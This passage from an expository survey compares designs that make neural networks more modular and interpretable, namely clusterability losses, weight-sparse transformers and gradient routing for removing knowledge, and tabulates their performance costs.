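A concept bottleneck requires people to name the parts in advance. Another approach requires only that the network form groups of neurons with few links between them, and each group's function is learned during training.

Early work suggested that ordinary training already produces some of this structure. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that trained networks are often easier to divide into clusters than networks with random weights. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) found no such difference when the training data were random and unlearnable, so the structure seems to come from what a network learns rather than from gradient descent alone.

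But being easier to divide than a random network is a low standard. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, found pretrained models very hard to cluster. A longer study, *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), measures this with *clusterability*. For a weight matrix $W$ whose inputs and outputs both fall into $k$ clusters,

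$$C = \frac{\sum_{\text{same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} W_{ij}^2}.$$

If a layer has two weights of 3 inside clusters and two weights of 1 between them, then $C = 18/20 = 0.9$. A random matrix with two equal clusters scores about 0.5, and the best division the team could find in an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs scored about 0.6.

To make networks more modular, the 2024 paper adds an "enmeshment loss" that discourages links between clusters. The 2025 version rewards clusterability directly:

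$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda C.$$

This has the same effect as penalizing $1 - C$, the share of squared weight that runs between clusters. The researchers divide the neurons into equal blocks before training. They tried choosing the initial clusters more carefully, but any advantage disappeared during training.

In a CIFAR-10 network with four clusters, individual clusters specialized in particular kinds of object. One cluster could recognize deer with the other three switched off, and the network could no longer recognize deer without it. Removing every connection that doesn't help with a given label leaves a *circuit*, and circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more weights on average than those in the clustered one. A small transformer learned modular addition perfectly while reaching almost complete clusterability.

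Golechha and colleagues report no loss of overall performance in these experiments. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* found that simple networks lost little accuracy when trained for clusterability. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) used an earlier, related method that gives every neuron a position in space and penalizes long connections. It also found modular structure on simple tasks.

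The largest test used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and only fine-tuned it. The team switched on one of the four clusters at a time, using examples that the model normally gets right. No single cluster was enough to get the right answer on about 30% of the examples in an ordinary fine-tuned model, compared with about 1% in the clustered model. But the main run clustered only the input matrices of the feedforward layers. All the clusters still read from and write to the same residual stream, so a later cluster can use what an earlier one wrote there. High clusterability in one matrix therefore doesn't mean an engineer could change one cluster without affecting the others. Golechha and colleagues leave the trade-off between clusterability and performance in larger models to future work.

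Grouping individual neurons may also miss separation that exists in a network. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tried to separate grammar from meaning in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. On one measure of separation, grouping individual neurons scored 0.33, rotating the representation first scored 0.85, and allowing any invertible linear map scored 0.94. So a network that is hard to divide by neuron can be much easier to divide in another basis, though separate directions in a representation may not be computed by separate weights.

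Designers can divide language models by architecture instead. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) separates channels of information in a 29-million-weight model, which performs 8% worse with fully independent channels and 2.5% worse with a milder version. *CORTEX* (2026) divides an ordinary model's weights into shared and specialized groups according to the gradients from different subjects, and reports a lower loss than without the division, so separation need not always worsen performance. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, are the most common modular design. But their routing is usually designed to use all the experts equally, as *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so an expert need not have a meaningful role.

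### Weights that are mostly zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restrict connections much more severely. They trained small transformers to predict Python code, and in the sparsest ones only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. After every training step, their method keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. It keeps all the weights at first and gradually keeps fewer, which leaves time during training to identify the connections that matter.

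To measure the effect, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other neuron was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task. Together, the two tests showed that the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the tasks.

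Some circuits are small enough to follow in full. The one that closes a quoted string has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to locate the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this error, as did dense models of similar ability. Because the prediction was about new inputs, its success is much better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a tidy diagram would be.

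Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models, both to train and to run. Better software could reduce this gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and its circuits easier to read. However, the team struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

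The circuits also aren't isolated from the rest of the model. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses nine of them. Editing one of these components could therefore affect other behaviour, though an engineer would have far fewer connections to check than in a dense model. The main components of the bracket-counting circuit have 283 connections.

Later work supports the claim that sparse models are easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights one by one, but could not do the same for a dense model with 70 million weights.

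Sparse models might also help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that convert its activations into those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which then became much more likely to choose the other type. They describe these results as preliminary, and the dense model had only four layers.

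### Choosing which data may change which weights

*Gradient routing* leaves the architecture almost unchanged and decides which training examples may update which weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with stop-gradients that depend on the example. A layer passes on

$$h' = m \odot h + (1-m) \odot \mathrm{sg}[h],$$

where $m$ is a list of zeros and ones, called a mask, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The output is the same as without the mask, but the error signal passes back only through the units where $m$ is 1. In a steering network with two hidden units, one could use the mask $(1, 0)$ for day images and $(0, 1)$ for night images. The errors made at night would then never change the weights leading into the first unit, although both units would still contribute to every steering command.

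In one test, the team trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and used gradient routing to try to confine what it learned about forests to extra neurons. After training, they deleted those neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories. When every forest story was labelled, simply leaving those stories out of the training data removed the knowledge more robustly than gradient routing did. When some labels were missing, gradient routing worked better than leaving out the labelled stories. But the model also got worse at the other stories, and more so when routing was applied to more of the data.

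Routing still works with missing labels because of what Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also help to predict unlabelled ones. This reduces the error that all the weights share, so training pushes the rest of the model less to learn about forests. The same thing happened in Webb and colleagues' ensembles, where one strong network left little for the others to learn. In routing, this training coupling helps to create the separation. A rival method that used only one of two subnetworks for each story showed no absorption.

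The same team then confined virology to a small region of a model with 700 million weights, using only 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to decide what to route. Deleting the region increased the loss by 1.69 nats on hazardous biology text and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. The model then trained for 32 steps on ordinary text to recover and for up to 20 steps on two biology documents to relearn. The damage was selective only after this retraining, when the loss remained 0.18 higher on biology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

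The initial damage occurs because the rest of the model comes to rely on the region that engineers plan to delete. Routing controls what each region learns, but every forward pass still uses the whole network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by switching the region off for some of the ordinary text during training, so that the other weights learn to work without it. It also masks the gradients of the weights, which blocks fewer useful error signals than masking activations.

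They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, confined biology to a dedicated region and deleted it. Compared with ordinary training, the model needed 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general topics. To test whether the knowledge was really gone, they then trained the model on biology and counted the tokens it needed to get back to an ordinary model's loss:

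| How the team removed biology | Tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Scrambling a finished model's biology representations | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Routing biology and deleting the region | 92 million |

By this test, deletion worked about as well as never showing the model the articles. In smaller models, with 8 to 64 million weights, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the remaining weights as model size increased.

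Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, using models of up to 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. They froze an existing model and added two sets of new weights, one of which they later deleted. When an imperfect automatic monitor flagged unwanted behaviour, training on that example changed only the disposable set. Deleting that set removed nearly all of the unwanted behaviour, including kinds the monitor could not detect, and kept most of what the model had learned about the intended task. But the method separates only what the model learns in this last stage of training, not what the frozen model had already learned.

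Ordinary models sometimes confine an ability to a small region without routing. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found abilities that depended on a few attention heads and disappeared when the researchers switched those heads off. With routing, engineers can choose the region before training begins.

### Comparing the prices

| Design | Largest test | Price | Remaining coupling | Comparison |
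|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint concept bottleneck, Koh and colleagues | Two image tasks | None on x-rays; 19.9% error against 17.5% on birds | Units can leak | Like for like |
| Concept layer, Madsen and colleagues | 8 billion weights | Scores within about 10% of similar models | Unnamed remainder | Not comparable: different data, design and computation |
| Clusterability loss, Golechha and colleagues | GPT-2 small, fine-tuned | None reported | Shared residual stream | Like for like, but small tasks |
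| Separate channels, *The Dual-Stream Transformer* | 29 million weights | 2.5% to 8% | Depends on how far channels mix | Only within that design |
| Sparse weights, Gao and colleagues | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Circuits share components | At equal ability |
| Routing from the start, Shilov and colleagues | 254 million weights | 6% more computation | Some leakage into other weights | At equal loss on general topics |
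| Routing in added weights, Ward and colleagues | 8 to 32 billion weights | Little or none on the intended task | Frozen model unaffected | Not comparable: only added weights learn |

These penalties are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Suppose the loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is computation. Needing 6% more computation is then equivalent to a loss about 0.3% higher, and needing 100 times as much to a loss about 26% higher. On that assumption, the penalty for routing biology is much smaller than the gap of 1% to 3% that remains for language models trained in separate blocks.

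The penalty tends to grow with how much of the network the designers try to separate. Confining one subject to one region carries a small penalty, because the rest of the network can stay as entangled as ordinary training leaves it. Forcing every computation through a few connections carries an extremely large one. The service view correctly predicts that accuracy falls when the interface is too narrow, as in the bird example, but in the x-ray example a well-chosen interface loses no accuracy. The design view predicts this wide range of penalties.

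### Scale and further training

Most of these separations may disappear if training continues without the constraint that produced them. Even after modular training has reduced a weight between two clusters to exactly zero, its gradient can be large, because neither the error signal nor the upstream activation has to be zero. If engineers then remove the clusterability term and fine-tune on the task alone, the first step will usually reconnect the clusters. The same applies to a sparse transformer if they stop resetting its small weights to zero. In a jointly trained concept bottleneck, removing the concept loss leaves nothing to keep each unit representing the concept it is named after.

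A convincing test would train each design at three sizes, such as 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion weights, with several random seeds. At each size, it would also train an ordinary network with the same data and total computation, counting any computation the separation requires. The difference in loss between the two would measure the effect of separation, and comparing that difference across sizes would show whether the effect changes with size.

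Researchers would then continue training every model on new data for perhaps a tenth of its original length. One copy would keep the constraint and another would use only the task loss. At regular intervals they would alter one part and measure the effects elsewhere. The right measure depends on the design:

- For a concept bottleneck, correcting a concept should make the answers more accurate, and the true concepts should predict them about as well as the units do.
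- For clusters and sparse circuits, removing one part should damage its own task and leave the others within a limit set in advance.
- For gradient routing, relearning the deleted subject should take as long as it takes a model that never saw it.

As a control, they would make equally large changes to randomly chosen parts of the ordinary network.

If the copies that kept the constraint stayed separable at every size, and the constraint's drawbacks did not grow, developers could rely on the separation as long as they kept the constraint in every update. If the copies without the constraint also stayed separable, the separation would hold even when someone else fine-tunes the model, which matters most for models with public weights.
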